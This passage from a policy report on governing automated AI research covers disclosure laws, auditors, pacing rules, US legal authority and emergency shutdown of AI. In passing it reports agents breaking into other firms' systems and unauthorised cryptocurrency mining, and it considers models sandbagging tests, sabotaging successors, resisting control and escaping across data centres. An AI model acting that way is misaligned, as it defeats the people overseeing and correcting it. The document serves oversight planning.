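An alarm about research automation would probably take longer to raise than one about hacking. If a model breaks into a well-defended browser, experts can confirm it the same week, but a company needs several models and months of scores to establish that progress has doubled. The rules may also be out of date by the time someone needs them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered its original framework, written largely in 2023,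 obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

### When the public would find out

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It covers released models and any internal ones that pose significantly more risk from research automation or misalignment than earlier models did. It must also include any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly more of these risks than any model it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

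The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination. If it fails to recognise the danger, the public may have to wait for the next regular report. A report's information can be up to 30 days old, so a change just after one report's cut-off date might not appear for seven months. In the r = 1.5 example, software that had already doubled once would improve by a further factor of about 16 in that time. If Anthropic recognised the danger at once and published a month later, the software would improve by a factor of only 1.3 before publication.

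These reports do contain new information. The August one revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because the company disclosed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

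### What the law requires

Four laws could require a company to disclose something relevant:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Most relevant duty | Would it reveal a speed-up inside a company, and how soon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Possibly within about three months, but only to officials, and only if the company saw it as a catastrophic risk |
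| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework. Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Probably only if it led to an incident |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Perhaps, if auditors looked for it, but not before 2028 and up to a year late |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models in force since August 2025 | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP in training, or of learning that a model will | No. It would reveal a large training run, perhaps before the run was finished |

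The two state laws with incident deadlines, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require quick reports, but deliberately speeding up research doesn't count as an incident. Even a serious loss of control may not count. SB 53, for example, treats loss of control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. IFP points out that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Both laws make companies publish frameworks that cover internal models, but neither requires anything specific to automated research.

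Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its law may matter more than other states' laws, because auditors won't have to wait for the company to notice a problem. But the audits are annual, so an intelligence explosion that began just after one audit might be over before the next.

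The EU's duty is the only one of the four triggered directly by an amount of compute, which makes it the least useful against a software intelligence explosion. A company that used an existing model to do its research would have no new training run to report. The Act mainly covers models on the European market, so a model kept inside an American company might not be covered at all. Because leading models routinely pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the Commission would learn little about the pace of research from one more notification.

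The companies treat these duties as separate from their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* handles legal compliance and uses compute thresholds from the law, but its *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on those thresholds. A model could therefore cross them without raising concern at OpenAI, or the other way round.

### Bills in Congress

Three federal bills would get closer to the problem. IFP described them as follows in August:

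- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. They would also have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents and would have to state whether internal use was involved.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on some models that a company uses only internally, including certain models that can speed up AI research.
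- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report AI security flaws, broken laws or dangers to the public.

All three were still pending in August. Any that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its session on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

The AI Incident Reporting Act is the only one of the three that treats research automation as reportable in itself. It applies to a model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Read literally, this covers a model that starts improving AI without being told to, but it might not cover thousands of AI systems doing research as instructed, which is the more likely way for an intelligence explosion to begin.

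IFP would like companies to publish much more, including how they divide their compute, how often humans review the AI's work, and how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI rather than people. It thinks most of the technical information is already common knowledge among leading companies, so publishing it would reveal little to competitors. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-3's design and training data in detail in 2020. But IFP doesn't want the law to require these disclosures, and would limit legal duties to risk management. That would protect trade secrets, but companies could still withhold the figures most likely to reveal an acceleration, and they would have the most reason to do so when the figures began to show one.

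### Auditors who can't be sent away

METR has seen more of Anthropic's research than any other outsider whose findings are public, but only because Anthropic agreed to it, and on the company's terms. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a risk report covers a model that crosses the research threshold and the report omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. For a model just below it, where the dispute was in October, Anthropic wouldn't have to get a review unless its Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for one. The trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, gained that power in April.

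When a compulsory review does happen, the terms are fairly good. The reviewers see almost everything, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish their disagreements if they leave out confidential details. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Voluntary review has had some effect too. After studying the February report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines of METR's updated review, though Anthropic is not obliged to invite METR back.

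National banks in the United States can't pick a friendlier examiner or end an examination that is going badly. Their supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, stations examiners at the largest ones. The examiners can demand any record and question staff under oath, and the banks pay for the supervision through fees.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposes something similar for AI in *How to pace the US frontier*. Auditors would have about as much access as a privileged employee, so they could check, for example, whether compute that a company said was serving customers really was. IFP proposes a milder version, in which staff from CAISI, the government's AI standards centre, would work inside the companies. Either arrangement could shorten the delay from months to days, because an embedded auditor would see the quota tables and internal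 test scores at about the same time as the managers.

Cost is the weakest objection. METR needed fewer than three full-time staff at Anthropic. IFP wants CAISI to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year for all its work. That yearly budget is less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in an average day last summer. Finding qualified people would be harder than paying them, since the companies are trying to hire the same experts.

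Leaks are a more serious concern. An auditor who understood why a company's research had sped up could help a rival speed up too, and foreign spies would have one more person to target. The law can reduce this risk, as it does with bank examiners, who can go to prison for leaking what they learn. Auditors could also report their conclusions without the evidence. The public would then have to trust them, as it already must with much of METR's work, but the company wouldn't control the wording.

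The hardest problem is capture, in which supervisors come to see things the way the company does. AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to call their systems safe, and doubts that an institution able to resist this pressure would be easy to build. It suggests averaging several assessors' judgements, with the same weights for every company, so that no company benefits from finding one sympathetic reviewer. It also worries that a hostile government could use subjective risk ratings to punish a company it disliked. Auditors who check only measurable things, such as how many chips are doing research, would be harder for either companies or governments to misuse.

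Giving auditors access doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's review found that the supervisors had missed some of the bank's weaknesses and hadn't pushed hard enough to get the others fixed. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in June, when they let the hacking test continue despite an alert. An auditor's warning therefore needs a deadline and someone with the power to enforce it.

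### Employees who speak up

Employees may notice an acceleration before any auditor does, and some are worried. IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. But telling an outsider what one's employer is doing is much riskier than signing a letter with a thousand colleagues.

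SB 53 protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a catastrophic danger created by their company's activities, or a violation of the law. Its main protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who saw a worrying graph of research speeding up might not qualify. Even a safety researcher would have to argue that the graph showed a catastrophic danger, because speeding up research isn't illegal.

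Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the reports. It promises not to retaliate, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. But if an employee believes that progress has doubled and the executives sincerely believe it hasn't, the employee may have no breach to report. Fewer people are also now in a position to notice a breach. Since July, Anthropic has had to share its unredacted risk reports with only 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance.

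Three dismissals at OpenAI showed how uncertain the position of such employees can be. On 9 October 2026 the company announced it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

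The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to inform an outside evaluator could share something the rules don't allow, especially if the rules are vague. But a colleague who learned of a sudden acceleration the following week would have had good reason to hesitate before calling METR. A law could remove much of the risk to employees by giving auditors the right to interview any of them in private and making it illegal to punish them for answering. AI Futures Project thinks such interviews, backed by harsh penalties for companies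 that cheat, might even be enough to check how a company divides its compute.

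## How could AI development be slowed without stopping it?

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down. "Pacing" means limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves, without necessarily stopping it. Several designs for pacing now exist, and auditors inside the companies could probably enforce the simplest ones without new technology. The legal basis is weaker, because Congress hasn't passed a law for this purpose and companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break antitrust law.

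### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the petition's list of signatures from the first day. It has 1,134: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere. A week later there were more than 1,300, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026), in which the New Jersey congressman backed the petition.

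Many of the signatories are senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing. He also quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn, that puts the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's.

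The statement asks the government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research later if needed, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy expert who had talked to many of the signatories and said they wanted only the option of a pause.

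They turned to the government because each company faces what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. All might be better off if everyone slowed down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the statement plays down the danger. The statement says society may need time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but Soares doubts either would hold back AI systems that were rapidly improving themselves. Mowshowitz replies that the vague wording let people with very different views sign. The vagueness probably explains the number of signatures, but it also left open what the tools should do.

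In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to first put outside evaluators inside every leading company, then agree on limits among companies in democracies, and finally seek agreements with other governments. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes even an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

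### A temporary pause

The AI Futures Project published four options for the United States about a week after the statement. The group proposes starting with a temporary pause, because that needs the least preparation, and then moving to methods that are harder to run but do less damage.

During the pause, companies couldn't improve their best models, including internal ones. The government could enforce this by requiring them to use their compute only to serve outside customers and to leave the rest idle. Auditors would then only have to check whether any chips were doing something else.

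During the pause, no company could train a more capable frontier model. But AI Futures Project warns that companies might stockpile large amounts of training data to use when the pause ended. Their human researchers could also keep making existing models cheaper to run. Companies would therefore quickly recover some of the lost progress after the pause, which is one reason to treat a pause as a stopgap.

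Pausing after a dangerous test result is an older idea with wide support among experts. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought AI companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

### Minimum shares of compute

A gentler rule would let companies keep developing new models with a small part of their compute. AI Futures Project suggests that at least 70% should go to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that the company publishes, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Here is what that would mean for the company in the earlier example, which had moved 80% of its 800,000 chips into research:

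| Use | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 160,000 chips | 560,000 chips |
| Published safety research | – | 200,000 chips |
| Making models more capable | 640,000 chips | 40,000 chips |

The publication requirement exists because safety and capabilities research overlap, and a regulator would struggle to tell them apart. A company that used the safety share to make its models more capable would pay for all the work and then have to give the results to its rivals. AI Futures Project still expects some results to help with capabilities, and assumes that they are worth about another 5% of the company's compute. In the example, this leaves the equivalent of 80,000 chips, an eighth of what the company had before.

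If AI did all the research, and progress slowed in proportion to the cut in chips, the first four doublings in the r = 1.5 example would take about 24, 19, 15 and 12 months, instead of 3, 2.4, 1.9 and 1.5. The rule would add 21 months to the first doubling but only 10.5 to the fourth. In AI Futures Project's own model, too, most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak, when people need that time least.

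A fixed percentage also loses its effect as companies buy more chips. If Anthropic's stock of chips grew as fast as its spending on compute, fourfold a year, that growth would cancel out an eightfold cut in research compute in 18 months. AI Futures Project therefore proposes that the government regularly test internal models and raise the minimum shares if the models improve too fast.

To enforce the rule, auditors would have to check that customers were real. An AI company could pay another firm to generate training data, count that firm as a customer, and buy the data back. AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. A company might also train its models to do badly on the government's tests. Auditors could look for this by giving a model extra training on AI research tasks to reveal hidden abilities, and by having other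 AI systems search the company's research for signs of such training.

If safety researchers had to publish everything, they would avoid experimenting on the company's newest methods so as not to reveal them, and their work might become less relevant to the models that matter most. AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, allowing some redactions, and raising the share only if the results look useful.

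### Older models for research

As an alternative to compute shares, the government could limit which models do the research. AI Futures Project's best guess is that companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The faster AI was improving, the more this would hold a company back:

| Time for software to double in efficiency | How far a nine-month-old model is behind |
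|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times |
| 3 months | 8 times |
| 1 month | 512 times |

The rule would be little burden if progress stayed slow, so people who doubt that an explosion is coming might accept it. In AI Futures Project's model, the rule allows faster progress than compute shares do while AI is weaker and slower progress once AI is stronger, which is closer to what the rule's designers want. It would also delay when a model could sabotage its successor's training.

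Enforcement would be harder than counting chips, because auditors, probably with the help of AI, would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it was AI research. AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible after some trial and error. Any exception for safety research or testing would give companies a reason to relabel their work, so AI Futures Project would drop the exceptions if they proved too easy to exploit. A rule based only on training dates also wouldn't prevent a company from getting more out of its old models by improving the scaffolding around them.

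The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed a stricter version, in which a company would have to release a model publicly before using it for its own AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears the incentives would be "too perverse". For example, a company with a dangerous model would have a new reason to release it.

### A ceiling on risk

All these rules slow progress whether or not it is dangerous. AI Futures Project would eventually prefer to limit the danger directly. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk of causing an irreversible catastrophe over the coming period, and the company would have to keep that risk below a set maximum.

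It gives an example with a limit of roughly 1% a month. The assessors think that a full-speed intelligence explosion would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of AI taking over. They also think that the United States could bring this down to about 40% while staying ahead of China. If three companies each used their full 1% every month for 18 months, the total risk would be

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%.

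AI Futures Project calls this limit "enormously high". It notes that American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread over a month is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the catastrophe would be far worse than a plane crash.

A monthly limit also does not cap the total risk. If the companies in the example took three years instead of 18 months and used their full allowance every month, the total risk would rise to 66%. Regulators would have to lower the monthly limit as the period got longer, or set a limit for the whole period.

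The advantage of a risk ceiling is that a company could meet it in ways other than slowing down, such as withdrawing a model that had misbehaved, spending more on monitoring, or choosing a safer design that was ten times less efficient. But the limit depends on numbers nobody knows how to estimate well, and companies might neglect long-term safety research that didn't improve the current month's score. AI Futures Project expects this option to work best if done well, but thinks it needs the most preparation.

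Its researchers disagree about whether to slow AI aggressively now. They all want to slow it aggressively once companies would rather fire every human software engineer than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point fall between 2027 and 2030. Until then, they recommend trials, starting with a safety share of 5 to 20%.

### A speed limit

Chan and colleagues recommend a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. Governments would also set safety requirements for continuing development, monitor the riskiest experiments and be able to shut them down, and require automated research to run on isolated networks. Isolation wouldn't slow research much, but it would make an incident like the attack on Hugging Face less likely. Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, are among the paper's many authors, so the idea has some support inside the companies it would limit.

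Suppose a regulator capped growth on Anthropic's capability index at 15.5 points a year, one estimate of the company's pace before it sped up. At its later pace of 28.8 points a year, Anthropic would reach that limit in about six and a half months and have to wait until the following year to go further.

Models improve in jumps, though, and a company can't know exactly how capable a model will be before training it. The limit might therefore have to apply to using a model instead of making one. Measuring the speed-up is a bigger problem. METR's estimates of how much Anthropic had sped up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumptions, so the company could probably find a reasonable method that put it under the limit. The regulator would have to choose the method in advance.

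Under IFP's more conditional approach, companies would move chips from research back to customers only if automated research became too dangerous. This avoids slowing down too early. But someone has to decide when research has become too dangerous, and software may improve quickly in the meantime. In the r = 1.5 example, it improves about fivefold in the first six months.

### OpenAI's proposal to measure limits by perplexity

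Any shared limit needs a shared measure. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A pretrained model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that it gave to the correct token, and

perplexity = e^loss.

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The first two scores below come from The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and the last is Pachocki's own forecast:

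| Loss | Perplexity | What happened, or might happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Models began to solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 2.0 | Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities", but doesn't know which |

OpenAI's chief scientist proposes that developers agree not to pass a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a replacement for monitors that read a model's chain of thought, since he expects today's methods of checking models to keep getting worse. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he also called for voluntary slowdowns in an earlier essay.

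A compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Perplexity has an advantage here because a better-trained model gets a lower loss however the company achieved it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who made a similar point but wasn't sure that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

Companies can't yet compare their scores. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 800. The one that splits the page into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token, while the one that splits it into 1,250 has a loss of 0.64 and seems to have passed Pachocki's window already. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters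 would fix this, but everyone would still need to use the same test text. An outside body would have to keep that text secret, because a company could train on it to change its score.

OpenAI adopted the idea as company policy on 30 November. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman and Brockman also said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that this had hurt its competitive position.

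Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning. His best example, given in the Rupture Brief, is that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss alone would have missed this 15.5-point gap, which came entirely after pretraining and equals a year of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace.

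Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. ROME's developers described its unauthorised cryptocurrency mining as a side effect of reinforcement learning, which supports his concern. Pachocki did ask for "other measurements" alongside perplexity, so the two companies may disagree less than the exchange suggests. A limit on both loss and a capability index would close the gap Kaplan describes. Kaplan's reply also includes embedded evaluators, while The Rupture Brief found no outside checks in either of OpenAI's essays.

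### What US law allows

A president who wanted to slow AI quickly would have to rely on laws that Congress passed for other purposes. Export controls have already worked to some extent. In mid-2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with them, and Nolan reports that the government also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures affected who could use the models. Export controls can also restrict research inside a company, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee in the United States counts as an export. But they wouldn't stop American employees or the company's AI systems from continuing the research.

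The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president more direct power over industry. Title I lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and require companies to fill defence orders before any others. The government could, for example, place priority orders for so much compute that little was left for training new models. AI Futures Project lists the Act as one possible way to control the supply of compute.

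Using the Act this way would be legally risky. Congress passed it during the Korean War to increase industrial production, and a court might doubt that it covers an order to produce less. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that there is no other reasonable way to meet defence needs. Title I also expires unless Congress renews it. The Act provides a firmer basis for collecting information. President Biden used it in 2023 to require companies to report their largest training runs, in the order that President Trump later revoked.

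Emergency economic powers look even less suitable. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate transactions involving foreign property during a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of great economic importance.

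The ruling left the power to block foreign transactions in place, so the president might still use IEEPA to stop a Chinese company from renting American chips. An order telling an American company to slow the research it runs on American chips would be much harder to justify. Government lawyers could point to the company's foreign investors or customers, but a court that didn't read "regulate" and "importation" as authorising tariffs might not read them as authorising limits on AI research either. The president also couldn't simply claim an inherent power to act. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in wartime because Congress hadn't authorised it.

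A new law would avoid most of these problems. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, so it could set a limit, send auditors into companies and specify the penalties. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests a law built on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". Some designs would still invite lawsuits. For example, companies forced to publish valuable code might sue for compensation, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution.

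Companies might be able to slow development sooner by agreeing to do so among themselves, but such an agreement could break antitrust law. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever the reasons for it. Individuals can go to prison for up to ten years, and anyone harmed can sue for three times their losses.

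Antitrust law may not excuse an agreement between AI companies to stop training, even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that they couldn't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to stop training would be making a similar argument. A shared testing standard would probably carry less legal risk, because courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition.

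Lawfare argues that this uncertainty already discourages AI companies from working together on safety, and that policymakers should offer clearer protection. It also quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if rivals verifiably did the same. There are at least three ways to reduce the legal risk:

- Companies can lobby together. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that a joint campaign for a new law doesn't violate the Sherman Act, even if the law would reduce competition. A petition like the July statement is on safe ground.
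- Each company can slow down by its own decision. That is legal, but it leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place.
- The president can approve a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The president has to find a possible direct threat to national defence, and the attorney general has to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would do.

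Section 708 may be the quickest route for companies that want to slow down, and unlike Title I, it doesn't expire. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Limiting what companies produce would be a new use, and a court might reject it. An agreement under Section 708 also wouldn't bind a company that refused to join.

### The costs of slowing down

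Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He expects AI to help cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and if he is right, even a one-year delay could lead to many deaths. Compute shares would offset some of the loss by giving customers more of today's AI, since the company in the example would have three and a half times as many chips to serve them, but patients would still wait longer for discoveries that need a more capable model.

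Governments could also abuse the power to slow AI down. Nolan describes the restrictions of mid-2026 as chaotic, with few rules and little transparency. A government could use similar powers to favour a friendly company. Compute shares would be harder to misuse than risk estimates, because they apply equally to every leading company. An official could still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but AI Futures Project expects that to be easier to catch. Being harder to misuse is a good reason to start with compute shares, even if a risk ceiling would work better in theory.

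Critics also suspect the companies of seeking rules that would protect them from competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under a plan from the company that is winning the race. O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed the statement, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that every signatory he knows is sincere.

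He may well be right, but sincere people can propose rules that happen to help their employers. How a rule affects competition depends mainly on its design. A limit on perplexity or capabilities would hold back the leaders first and let smaller companies catch up. Compute shares would do less to change the ranking, because 5% of a large stock of chips is still more than 5% of a small one. Audits would cost small companies proportionally more, unless the rules exempted everyone far behind the leaders.

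The most serious objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if those companies stopped. Much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms, so its progress would slow too. American companies could use the time to protect their models from theft, which might even lengthen their lead. If China came too close, they could speed up again.

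This reply depends on the United States knowing how close China is, and a Chinese company could keep its best model secret, just as American companies do. A lead of a few months would also matter more if an intelligence explosion had begun, because the leader could make years of progress in that time. AI Futures Project itself thinks the United States could gain at most a year or so by slowing down on its own. A longer slowdown would require an agreement with China.

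## What would an emergency shutdown involve?

Pacing rules would take months to set up, but an emergency might leave only hours to act. An AI company can stop its own research jobs within minutes, and if it runs them separately from the systems that serve customers, most customers might not notice. Stopping a company from outside is much harder. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that US officials could not currently cut the power to an escaped AI system both quickly and legally. If the system had already spread around the world, there might be no reliable way to stop it.

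### From one job to many sites

The times in this table are rough estimates for a company that has prepared:

| Step | Who can do it today | How fast | What it interrupts | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a job | An engineer who controls the scheduler | Seconds to minutes | One experiment or training run, including any work since it last saved its progress | Every other job, and anything this one started elsewhere |
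| Withdraw a model from internal use | The company's leaders or security team | Minutes to block access, perhaps days to find every copy | Staff and agents who rely on the model | Older models and customers' versions |
| Isolate a cluster from networks | Network engineers at the company or its cloud provider | Minutes to hours | Customers who use the cluster, and remote monitoring | All the jobs inside |
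| Power down a site | The site's operator | Minutes to hours | Everything on the site | Copies at other sites |
| Shut down many sites at once | Each owner, for its own sites | Hours if the owners cooperate, otherwise perhaps weeks | Services across the economy | Small or undeclared sites, home computers, sites abroad |

A more drastic step isn't always more effective. If managers have handed too much research to AI, engineers should stop the research jobs. Disconnecting the cluster from outside networks would achieve little, because the research could continue inside it. If an AI system is breaking into other computers, engineers should disconnect the cluster first. This also preserves evidence in the machines' memory that a power cut would erase.

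*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends different responses to accidents and to AI systems that resist control. For accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to each other too fast for people to follow, it favours automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly. American stock exchanges already have circuit breakers, which halt trading for 15 minutes when the market falls 7% in a day. A circuit breaker for AI should disconnect the system if the breaker fails.

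An AI system that resists control would adapt to each measure, so people would have to escalate deliberately and keep every measure in place until they had checked that it worked. Gruetzemacher expects a sudden jump from shutting down one data centre to shutting down a great many, because a system that has spread beyond one site has probably spread to more than two or three.

### Why cutting the power may not work

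A power grid must always supply as much electricity as its customers use. When supply runs short, the grid operator calls on reserves and pays some large customers to use less. If that isn't enough, it orders utilities to disconnect customers, a step engineers call firm load shedding. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, ordered cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts.

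Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025, partly to make data centres share in such cuts. According to Utility Dive, new customers that need 75 megawatts or more must install shutoff equipment before they connect, and utilities can disconnect them during firm load shedding. The rule applies only to sites connected from January 2026 onwards, and the 50-megawatt site in the earlier example would be too small to be covered.

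COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas summary, lists the aims of Senate Bill 6's connection standards as supporting business, keeping the grid reliable and not building power lines that go unused. The law does not address dangerous AI. The shutoff equipment could still be useful in an AI emergency, but a utility would need some other legal authority to use it when the grid had plenty of power.

The law also lets ERCOT tell some large customers to run their own generators or use less power in a grid emergency, Compute Law Blog explains. Combs (2026) reports in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that a federal emergency order in October 2026 similarly allows large customers to be moved to backup power to prevent blackouts. A data centre on backup power stops drawing from the grid, but its chips keep running.

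Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Batteries typically last for minutes, until diesel generators take over, and many sites store enough fuel for a day or more. With 48 hours of fuel, the 50-megawatt site could perform another 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP after losing grid power. A site with its own gas turbines might not need the grid at all, so officials would have to shut off its gas or send someone inside.

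Cutting off many data centres at once could also endanger the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup power at the same time. Demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts within moments, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. A planned shutdown of many sites should therefore happen in stages, so that power plants have time to reduce their output.

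Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. If the company refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts, and cutting grid power would be a weak fallback. They criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

### What governments have planned

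RAND, an American research organisation, has published much of the planning so far. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that companies agree on escalation procedures and practise them regularly. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

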